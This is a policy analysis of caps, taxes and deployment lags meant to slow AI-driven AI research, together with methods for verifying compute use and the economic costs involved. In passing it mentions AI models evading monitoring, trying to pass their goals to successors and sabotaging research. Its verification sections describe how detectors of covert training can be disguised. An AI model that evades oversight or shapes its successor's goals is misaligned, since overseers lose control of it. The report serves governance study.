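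Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. His third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further concern that developers could spend the time at the limit finding better ways to train.

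Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would look closer to a common limit than it was. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but not Kaplan's three problems.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the purpose of a cap on research, but it is also the hardest to quantify. When METR tried to assess it at Anthropic, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A government could use such a measure to decide when to review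 a cap, but using it to decide how many chips a company must take off research would be hard to defend.

### A tax below the limit

Calero's plan puts a rising tax on research compute below the hard limit. He argues that the choice between a tax and a cap depends on how harm grows. If harm jumps once research passes some speed, as it might with a loss of control over AI, a cap is safer because it limits the amount of compute directly. If harm grows smoothly, as with jobs that disappear faster than people can retrain, a tax works better. Under a tax, companies drop their least valuable research, and the government knows roughly what the policy costs the industry, though not how much research will remain.

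Suppose the illustrative firm has a hard limit of 325,000 H100-equivalents for research. The first 50,000 are untaxed, and the tax rate on each additional chip then rises steadily to 200% of the rent at the limit. Renting one H100-equivalent for a year costs about $17,000. At 200,000 chips, the firm pays $1.4 billion a year in tax, and one more chip costs it 2.1 times the rent. At the limit, it pays $4.7 billion a year in tax, and the last chip costs three times the rent.

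If the firm stops at 200,000 chips, it is because another chip would bring in less than 2.1 times its rent. Better agents and algorithms can raise that return. Once even the 325,000th chip is worth more than three times its rent, the firm will use its whole allowance and the tax will no longer slow it. Calero sees this partly as an advantage, since companies can expand their research gradually instead of building up pressure behind a fixed limit, but he accepts that the tax loses its effect over time. The government would have to keep raising the rate to prevent that.

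Calero notes that the argument for letting the most valuable research continue also has an exception. The company willing to pay most may be the one closest to automating its research, which is the work the policy most needs to slow. A firm that expects to win the whole market would pay almost any tax, so in a race the policy has to rely on the hard limit. Calero also considers letting companies trade allowances, as they do with carbon emissions. He finds trading less attractive for compute because a FLOP used in frontier research is not equivalent to one used in a start-up, while a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it.

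### Restricting the research itself

A government could also forbid research that makes training more efficient. If it succeeded, a training-run cap could stay almost fixed. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties under an international agreement would cut the effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to about 1.2-fold. The limit of 10^27 FLOP would then have to fall by only 30% in two years, instead of 97%.

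That guess depends on governments being able to enforce the ban, and much of the research is easy to hide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight H100s, and one such cluster was enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. He sees some grounds for optimism, because tests at scale are easier to detect and he estimates that only some tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. But once AI systems can do the research, anyone with a copy of a good model and some hidden chips can continue it without those people. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

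Drafters would also have to define which research they mean, which Scher leaves open. Improvements in training data are especially hard to police because a developer can make them without any new algorithm. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-written text in the data or the subjects it covers, but such limits would also restrict ordinary products. Calero sees the political difficulty of telling companies, start-ups and academics what they may study as a reason to avoid restricting research. Scher warns that a government could abuse the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

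A narrower rule looks more practical. Inspectors would review the code of every large training run and reject any run that used a forbidden kind of new method. People could still make discoveries in secret, but they could not use them on the biggest clusters, where they would matter most. The rule fits a training-run cap well because inspectors already have to examine the same runs. It does little against a developer with a large hidden cluster.

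### Making new models wait

Under a deployment lag, a developer may not use a new model for AI research until a set time has passed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a lag of nine months. Better algorithms don't weaken the rule, because it sets a waiting period rather than a limit on computation.

The lag's effect also gets stronger as progress speeds up. The table assumes that research speed depends entirely on the best model a developer is allowed to use, and shows that speed as a percentage of what it would be without a lag. It leaves out the secondary effect of slower research delaying the next model.

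| Time in which new models double research speed | 14-day lag | 90-day lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 97% | 84% | 59% |
| 6 months | 95% | 71% | 35% |
| 2 months | 85% | 35% | 4% |

People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly lose little by accepting a lag, since on their view it will hardly restrict developers. The AI Futures Project adds that a lag delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

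On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making a lag law. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the proposal but calls for a longer wait. His group's model gives these median delays, assuming that the wait applies to every small improvement:

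| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days throughout take-off | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same group estimates that a 15% share cap would gain about a year, so a 90-day wait looks considerably weaker than the cap. The assumption about small improvements is also generous, because the words "significantly greater" would let a company advance in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait.

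Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes most of that gap by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor, then test that version for 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before any other internal use. Wang would let training continue during the wait, because stopping it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing and build up unused algorithms.

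Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start the clock only when the public can use the model. The reasoning, as Yedidia (2026) summarises it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that a company that does not trust a model with the public should certainly not trust it to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that holding back a release does little good if development and internal use continue.

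### Caps compared with lags

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (24 November 2026), Lifland and Dean rate a percentage cap on research compute as about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag is more valuable in the long run. They would use both if politics were not a constraint. They think the two policies are close enough in merit that supporters should back whichever is clearly easier to pass.

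The paper also considers a freeze, which bars models above a fixed level of capability from AI research altogether. A freeze doesn't loosen as the frontier advances, but someone has to choose the level and measure models against it, which raises all the difficulties of a capability-indexed cap.

Lifland and Dean were responding to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research. He mostly means a system in which a risk assessment decides whether a company may use a model. An example from the AI Futures Project's August proposal supports his preference. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, blocking deployment takes the model out of service until the company has fixed the problem, while cutting research compute leaves it working with fewer chips.

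However, a lag leaves gaps that a cap would fill. The developer can still run experiments, and it can run more copies of its older models as its chip fleet grows. With a lag, an auditor must still decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland argues that a lag also requires compute accounts, since a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored chips. A share cap gains the most from being combined with a lag, because the lag tightens as research accelerates, while the cap is weakening.

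### Time gained early and time gained late

The AI Futures Project raised an objection to its own compute shares. Keeping the share constant gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. That time would be more useful later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research and government.

Suppose AI has four stages of progress ahead, each taking half as long as the one before, and a cap makes every stage take three times as long. With a 90-day lag, each stage has to wait for the model from the previous one.

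| Stage | Months at full speed | Months the cap adds | Months the lag adds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The cap adds 45 months, but only three in the last stage. The lag adds at most 12 months in total, but in the last stage it could add as much time as the cap. In practice, the lag would add less, because the developer keeps working with its older models during each wait.

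The example somewhat understates the effect of the cap, which slows research more once AI does the work. A regulator could also tighten the cap as capability rises. If this slowed the last stage tenfold, that stage would last 13.5 months longer. Slowing the last stage is probably the best use for a capability-indexed cap, though the regulator would have only weeks to notice that the stage had begun.

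The early months also have advantages. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached the danger point until AI has passed it. Starting early sets a precedent and gives officials practice. If foreign competitors can steal a company's models, they have less to steal while the models are less capable. Calero similarly argues that lingering near dangerous capabilities raises the risk of theft and misuse unless people use the extra time to prepare.

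The objection is strongest for a country that acts alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States has roughly a year of lead to use, and months it uses early may not be available later. An international agreement would remove most of that constraint. The group's members agree that pacing should be aggressive once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly help, while others rate it as neutral or slightly good.

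## Can outsiders check that a developer keeps to its cap?

A developer can break any of these rules if it has chips that nobody is watching. Lifland therefore gives auditors two tasks. They must confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. A holdings cap depends mainly on the second task, and a usage cap depends on both.

### Counting the chips

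Several kinds of record help an inspector count a developer's hardware, and all of them have gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registries | Type and number of chips each buyer received | Unreported resale, smuggling, who rents the chips |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, chips without the feature |
| Data-centre power | How much equipment a site can run | Which chips they are and whose |
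| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling and power equipment | What is inside, small sites |
| Cloud contracts and usage records | Chips a developer rents, by type and hour | Chips it owns, providers outside the regulator's reach |

Sales records are most complete at the factory, where counting TSMC's output alone would cover most new advanced chips. Chips are harder to trace after the first sale. The news digest *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (AI Policy Daily, 2026) reports that a Chinese university with military ties bought Nvidia H200s through a local supplier, although the university has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001.

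A registry extends the paper trail by requiring every later owner of a chip to report too. Inspectors can then visit a site and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of them are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But a developer that exceeds a holdings cap has chips that are not on its list, and sampling the list won't find those. Inspectors would have to compare the number of chips made with the number registered, and treat the difference as the most that anyone could be hiding. IFP wants the US export-control agency to track sales of American chips, which would supply some of the data for that comparison.

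In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to identify the country, but it doesn't show which company is using the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Verification of Frontier AI* that developers can also get around location rules by renting data-centre capacity in other countries.

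Power draw gives only a rough estimate of how much compute a developer holds. Suppose inspectors know that the illustrative firm's computing equipment draws 1.11 GW but don't know which chips the firm has. The firm actually holds 1 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would estimate 770,000 (23% too low) if they assumed the chips were H100s and 1.34 million (34% too high) if they assumed GB200s. An inventory by chip type removes most of this error.

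Satellite images are more useful for finding a data centre than for counting what is in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes them as a supplement, less robust than its main methods.

Cloud companies probably have the best records on developers that rent their compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what these companies already collect for commercial reasons, including the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. They may also be able to detect a customer that splits up a job to stay below a threshold, as Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. An auditor could compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures with those of its cloud providers. Google owns most of the chips it uses, so independent records of those would have to come from the factories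 that make them.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The weighted chip-hours that Larsen and Dean propose are part of the most detailed scheme for checking usage, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. It has five steps:

1. **Log every job.** Besides the chip type and the hours, the company records the person or account responsible and the code, data or model involved. If a research agent launches an experiment, the log links the two, so an auditor can trace the experiment back to the agent. The log also includes transcripts of what models wrote, except where the company has agreed not to keep them.
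2. **Convert the hours.** The illustrative firm's fleet provides 336 million H100-equivalent-hours every two weeks, and the log has to account for all of them.
3. **Classify by purpose.** AI systems and people separate capabilities research from everything else. The company also estimates how much hardware was idle, such as spares, chips under repair and racks not yet in use.
4. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company discloses the breakdown, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
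5. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is a stronger check than you might expect from its size, because projects that use more compute are more likely to be in it. If a tenth of the compute in this group really belongs under capabilities research, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share is 2%, the chance is 45% for one sample, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one. Someone still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled from a description the company wrote, and the sample covers only logged jobs.

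Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their compute figures through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect a chief executive who might be liable to have the figures checked internally before publication. Even so, executives could lie, employees could stretch the definitions, or a group inside the company could deceive its leaders.

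Larsen and Dean do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. The count could be wrong because some compute is missing from the company's records or because the company labels research as something else. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with additional measures, even under significant pressure, but this is a projection for a scheme that companies have not yet built. Outsiders also have little practice at such audits, and METR reportedly never finished the one it had planned at Anthropic.

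### What a 6% error means

An error of 6% of a company's total compute matters far more under a usage cap than under a holdings cap, because the usage cap limits only a small part of the total.

| Cap on the illustrative firm | Allowed | Possible with a 6% error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings of 500,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 530,000 | 6% |
| 15% share for capabilities research | 150,000 | 210,000 | 40% |
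| 5% share for capabilities research | 50,000 | 110,000 | 120% |

Under the earlier rule of thumb for automated research, a 15% cap slows the firm by a factor of 3.1 if it complies, but by 2.4 if it uses 210,000 H100-equivalents. If the error were instead 6% of the research figure, the firm could reach only 159,000, and the slowdown would be nearly the same as under full compliance. A cautious regulator should plan for 210,000, since hidden or mislabelled compute could come from any part of the fleet.

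The regulator could limit reported research to 9% so that the true figure would be at most 15%. But an honest firm would then have 90,000 H100-equivalents for research instead of 150,000.

The error also limits how tight a cap can usefully be. A firm that reported no capabilities research might still be using 60,000 H100-equivalents for it. By the same rule of thumb, outsiders relying on the disclosures could not be sure of more than about a sixfold slowdown, however low the official cap. This is a serious problem for plans to tighten a cap sharply in the last stages before AI becomes dangerous.

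### Why each cap needs the other's data

An auditor can put a ceiling on research compute without examining any research, by subtracting the uses that are easier to confirm:

research compute ≤ compute held − confirmed customer use − other confirmed uses

The table shows this calculation for the illustrative firm today and under a 15% cap, assuming the firm would then give 70% of its compute to customers.

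| H100-equivalents | At present | Under a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute held | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Confirmed customer use | 250,000 | 700,000 |
| Ceiling on research after the first subtraction | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Safety work, monitoring and idle chips, if confirmed | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Ceiling after both subtractions | 650,000 | 150,000 |

Customer use is the easiest to confirm, but the auditor still has to estimate how many chips it took, because bills usually list tokens. A 10% error in that estimate would move the ceiling under the cap by 70,000 H100-equivalents, almost half the research allowance. The second subtraction is harder to confirm because it includes safety research.

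A usage cap can't be checked without a reliable count of holdings, because the auditor's calculation starts from the compute held. Suppose the firm has 1.1 million H100-equivalents but its inventory lists only 1 million. The auditor would still calculate a ceiling of 150,000 for research, while the firm could be using 250,000, even if every entry in its log were accurate.

A holdings cap also needs usage data, because an ownership register doesn't show which company decides what runs on a chip. Job records show how many of Google's chips its AI laboratory uses, or how many of Microsoft's run OpenAI's models. They also show short rentals that start and end between two inventories. A regulator that chose a holdings cap to avoid looking at jobs would still need some of these records for the companies that own clouds, though it would not have to judge what each job was for.

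### The White House accord's auditors

Six large American companies are already due to appoint outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). In September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

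That description does not include how many chips a company holds or how it uses them, so compute appears to be outside the auditors' remit. The companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, and the standards could add compute to the remit. Nvidia is one of the six companies, so this might let auditors compare the main chip seller's records with those of its customers.

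Another question is whether the auditors are independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question also applies to compute disclosures, especially if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Evidence from electricity

A regulator who distrusts a company's logs can look for physical signs of what its chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected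 at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Combining a whole day's readings cut the rate to about 0.1% per run, and the detector still caught 87% of runs under the most effective disguise the researchers tried. In a small test, that disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model. These figures are useful because in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. But they come from simulated data centres, and some workloads other than training have a similar rhythm and set off the detector.

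Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work on a single H200. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current sensor to a GPU and trained a monitor to recognize permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a way to combine the signals. The method can also fail without warning if the original recording of permitted work is corrupt.

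All these detectors distinguish training from running a finished model, so they suit a training-run cap or a ban on training. They help much less with a cap on research, because a research agent and a customer's chatbot are both finished models being run, and their power draw doesn't show who is using them.

Power draw is also a poor measure of how much computation a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's rated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format. The most demanding set of extra checks reduced the 116% to 5.9%.

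Even 5.9% is a lot for a company under a tight cap. The illustrative firm's chips run at 40% of peak capacity, so 5.9% of peak is about 15% of the computation they perform, as much as the firm's whole research allowance under the share cap. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and it comes from tests on single chips, so it may not hold for a fleet. For now, a power meter can support a company's logs but can't replace them.

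### Checks between rival states

In an agreement between the United States and China, neither side would trust the other's companies, auditors or chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and secret military uses of AI. One workable scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the evidence privately.

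The UN board seems more optimistic. It says people can verify, today or soon, the amount of compute, its location and how much goes to training or to running models. But some of its methods are audits that require access and some trust. Expert estimates for hardware that would work between rivals range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

| Claim | What rival states can do now | What a stronger check needs |
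|---|---|---|
| These chips are off | Send inspectors to confirm it | Continued access |
| This site has a certain number of chips | Count them, if the host allows it | Tamper-resistant seals or sensors |
| This site is not training a model | Gather indirect evidence, such as power use | Trusted meters, tested in real data centres |
| This job ran as declared | Very little without trust | Network monitors and a trusted cluster, or secure chips |
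| There is no large hidden data centre | Use satellites, spies and whistleblowers | Better intelligence and chip tracking |

Baker and colleagues would combine six sources of evidence, so that a cheat who defeats one still faces the others. Three of them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work, depend on people. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and physical sensors. A determined state could probably get around these until engineers solve a long list of problems.

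In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes how the traffic-based method might work on existing hardware. Simple devices copy the data passing through the network and compute a short digital fingerprint of it. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a sealed computer system. That system repeats the work, checks that the results match and releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. Cankaya thinks that, to be acceptable, the equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

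Random checks can deter cheating without catching every violation, provided the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If each fortnightly check had an independent 5% chance of exposing a violation, a cheat who continued for a year would have a 74% chance of being caught. That might be enough to protect an ordinary commercial rule, but it might not deter a government that expected a few months of secret research to give it a decisive lead. Faults would also produce mismatches, so the two countries would need to agree on how to tell an accident from a violation.

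Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP in a training run or the share of compute that goes to training, are not enough to expose covert AI development. This objection matters less for a cap, because a cap limits the total itself. But to check a cap on research, inspectors still need evidence about individual jobs, because they can't establish the research total without knowing which jobs were research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device for recording a cluster's traffic but doesn't specify which jobs should be allowed.

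Some of this equipment has reached the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo is testing a system that repeats computations on a rack of H200s, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has put sensors on racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack them and publish the results, including failures. IFP wants the US government to set up a government-industry consortium, test sites, prizes and one fully verifiable data centre. Researchers from the US and China are also working together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and conclude that they differ in maturity and need more testing.

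Five years after the Oxford report is 2030, the end of the period in which the AI Futures Project's members expect AI to automate coding fully. If states needed an agreement sooner, they would have to rely on cruder methods. Barnett describes the last resort, in which countries switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be easy to check, but customers would also lose the use of the chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not a specialist, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that better verification tools would let countries turn the data centres back on.

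## What does each cap cost, and what happens when it ends?

Most caps would take much less computing away from customers than a complete switch-off would, and some would give customers more than they have now. The table compares two ways of cutting the illustrative firm's research from 650,000 H100-equivalents to 150,000. Under a holdings cap, the whole fleet shrinks to 231,000 and the firm keeps the same split between research and customers. Under a 15% share cap, the fleet stays the same size and the firm gives customers all the chips freed from research.

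| | Fleet | Chips for customers | Value of customer services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 100 |
| Holdings cap | 231,000 | 58,000 | 48 |
| 15% share cap | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 173 |

The last column follows Gan in valuing customer services by the square root of the compute used to provide them. Doubling the compute makes the services only about 1.4 times as valuable, because customers use the first chips for what they value most.

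A holdings cap also takes chips away from low-risk uses of AI. Calero argues that society would lose income and the chance to test its institutions through wide use of weaker AI before stronger AI arrives. If the cap halts construction, data-centre owners lose heavily too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers.

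Developers have also committed to pay for hardware years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A holdings cap could force a company to break such agreements or pay for chips it is not allowed to switch on, whereas a usage cap lets it earn money from the chips.

### Can customers use the freed compute?

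The gain under the share cap depends on finding customers for half a million more chips, which looked easy for most of 2026. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering use at peak hours and that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

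The chip rental market showed signs of spare capacity by the end of the year. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers suspect some AI start-ups rented too much. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. A cap on all the leading developers would add far more capacity to this market, so prices would probably fall.

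Lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue. If the price of computing followed the value of the last chip in Gan's formula, tripling the chips for customers would cut the price by 42% and raise the firm's revenue by 73%. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's formula measures services rather than money. Revenue would rise less, or fall, if customers had little use for the extra capacity.

Extra revenue can also let a firm use more compute for research under a share cap. Suppose the firm earned $20 billion a year from customers before the cap and spends the additional $14.6 billion in revenue on renting chips. It could rent 850,000 more H100-equivalents at about $17,000 a year each. A 15% share of those would add about 130,000 to its research, nearly doubling the 150,000 it started with. A research cap fixed in chip-hours or FLOP would not grow with revenue, and a holdings cap would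 prevent the firm from adding the chips.

### What a delay costs customers

Customers of a company under a research cap also wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. Halving the share of compute used for research adds 4.1 months to this period, or 7.5 months if compute doesn't grow. Under the same equations, cutting the illustrative firm's research share from 65% to 15% adds 9.2 months.

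Gan also estimates how much customers lose from small changes, starting from a developer that gives half its compute to research, 35% to customers and 15% to safety. If one percentage point of compute is taken from customers, they lose services equal to 1.3% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If it is taken from research, they lose 2.1%, because better models arrive later, and so do the chips that research frees up when it finishes. That loss is 1.2% if the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers.

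Moving a percentage point of compute from research to customers gains customers 1.3% and loses them between 1.2% and 2.1%. On these figures, customers could end up slightly worse off over five years, even though they get more computing at first. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a finished AI arrives safely and that the research chips then go to the public. Gan separately counts the risk of catastrophe, which is the reason for having a cap.

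The loss from stopping customer service completely can look surprisingly small in such a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that spends 7.5 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services, because most of that value comes later, when models are better and chips more plentiful. Under a more cautious plan, they lose 13% of the five-year value, including everything from the first two years. Many businesses that depend on AI could not survive that long without it.

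### How quickly research can return

An overhang builds up when a developer could advance quickly but a cap prevents it. If a regulator lifted the illustrative firm's 15% cap, the firm could raise its research compute from 150,000 H100-equivalents to the original 650,000 as soon as it had moved customers off the chips. By the earlier rule of thumb for automated research, this 4.3-fold increase would make research about three times as fast. Contracts might slow the transfer of chips, but the firm would need no new hardware. In an emergency, it could use the whole fleet, a 6.7-fold increase.

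The longer the cap lasts, the larger the absolute increase in research compute when it ends. If the fleet quadrupled during a year under the share cap, lifting the cap would let research compute jump from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 2.6 million.

A training-run cap leaves a different overhang. If a limit of 10^26 FLOP ended, the firm could use all 650,000 of its research chips for a 90-day training run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the old limit.

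Under a holdings cap, the time to recover depends on which hardware is missing. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025:

| What the developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Chips to rent | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of chips to buy | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
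| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

To return from 231,000 H100-equivalents to a million, the firm would need about 304,000 GB200s and 640 megawatts for its computing equipment. If it had to build the sites, that would probably take one to three years. *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, quotes Amodei giving a similar figure, "a year or two". A company in a hurry might build faster, since xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A company that expected the cap to end could also order its chips and power equipment in advance.

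Renting could make the recovery much faster. Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 estimate that developers could rent hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, but Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that much larger deals are now possible. A holdings cap therefore delays the recovery only if few chips are available to rent.

### Does a short pause gain anything?

Calero argues that a slowdown matters most during a "critical window", when AI is capable enough for people to study its dangers but not yet dangerous. Because nobody knows exactly when the window will open, a six-month pause may end too early. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a pause, so progress afterwards is faster than it would have been, and developers may pass through the window in less time. Leicht likewise calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

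Gan's equations provide a rough test of this argument. The table assumes that the illustrative firm would also take 18 months at full speed. The last column shows how long the firm spends in the second half of the capability scale, where three-quarters of the danger lies in Gan's scenario.

| Policy | Months to finish | Months in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Research stops for the first 6 months | 20.4 | 2.5 |
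| Research stops for the first 12 months | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Research and fleet growth both stop for the first 12 months | 30.0 | 2.9 |
| 15% share cap throughout | 27.2 | 3.7 |
| Research fixed at 150,000 H100-equivalents throughout | 66 | 16 |

A 12-month pause in research delays the finish by only 5.2 months, because the firm resumes with four times as many chips. It also shortens the dangerous half, as Calero feared. If the chip fleet also stays the same size, the pause delays everything by a year and leaves the later pace unchanged. The fixed allowance has by far the largest effect, because it keeps research compute low when the firm would otherwise have the most.

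These figures come from one simple model, with no algorithmic progress while research is stopped. In practice, people would keep finding better algorithms even with few chips, so the rebound could be stronger. The model also gives research compute a weaker effect than the earlier rule of thumb, which would make the lasting caps look more effective.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. The cap must also end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause leaves a developer permanently one year behind.

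The same uncertainty affects how far a pause would set back the leading developer. If the developer can fully catch up afterward, it keeps its lead, but progress comes in a dangerous burst. If it only resumes from where it stopped, there is no burst, but it has lost a year to any competitor that kept going. An opponent of pauses therefore can't count both harms in full.

AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two cases. Developers learn from each large training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and research tools, and a company that stops making them loses some of these. Both are good reasons to doubt a full catch-up. But AI Impacts was writing about limits on training runs at a time when AI still did little research. A developer that has kept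 a large fleet and capable research agents could probably catch up faster today.

A cap can end suddenly, for example if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's advance frightens the government into repealing it. AI Impacts recommends planning for what comes after a cap, and prefers a cap that rises gradually to one that simply ends. Calero also prefers a rising cap, and adds that a large overhang makes a cap harder to enforce, because more people can afford to exceed the limit and they gain more by doing so.

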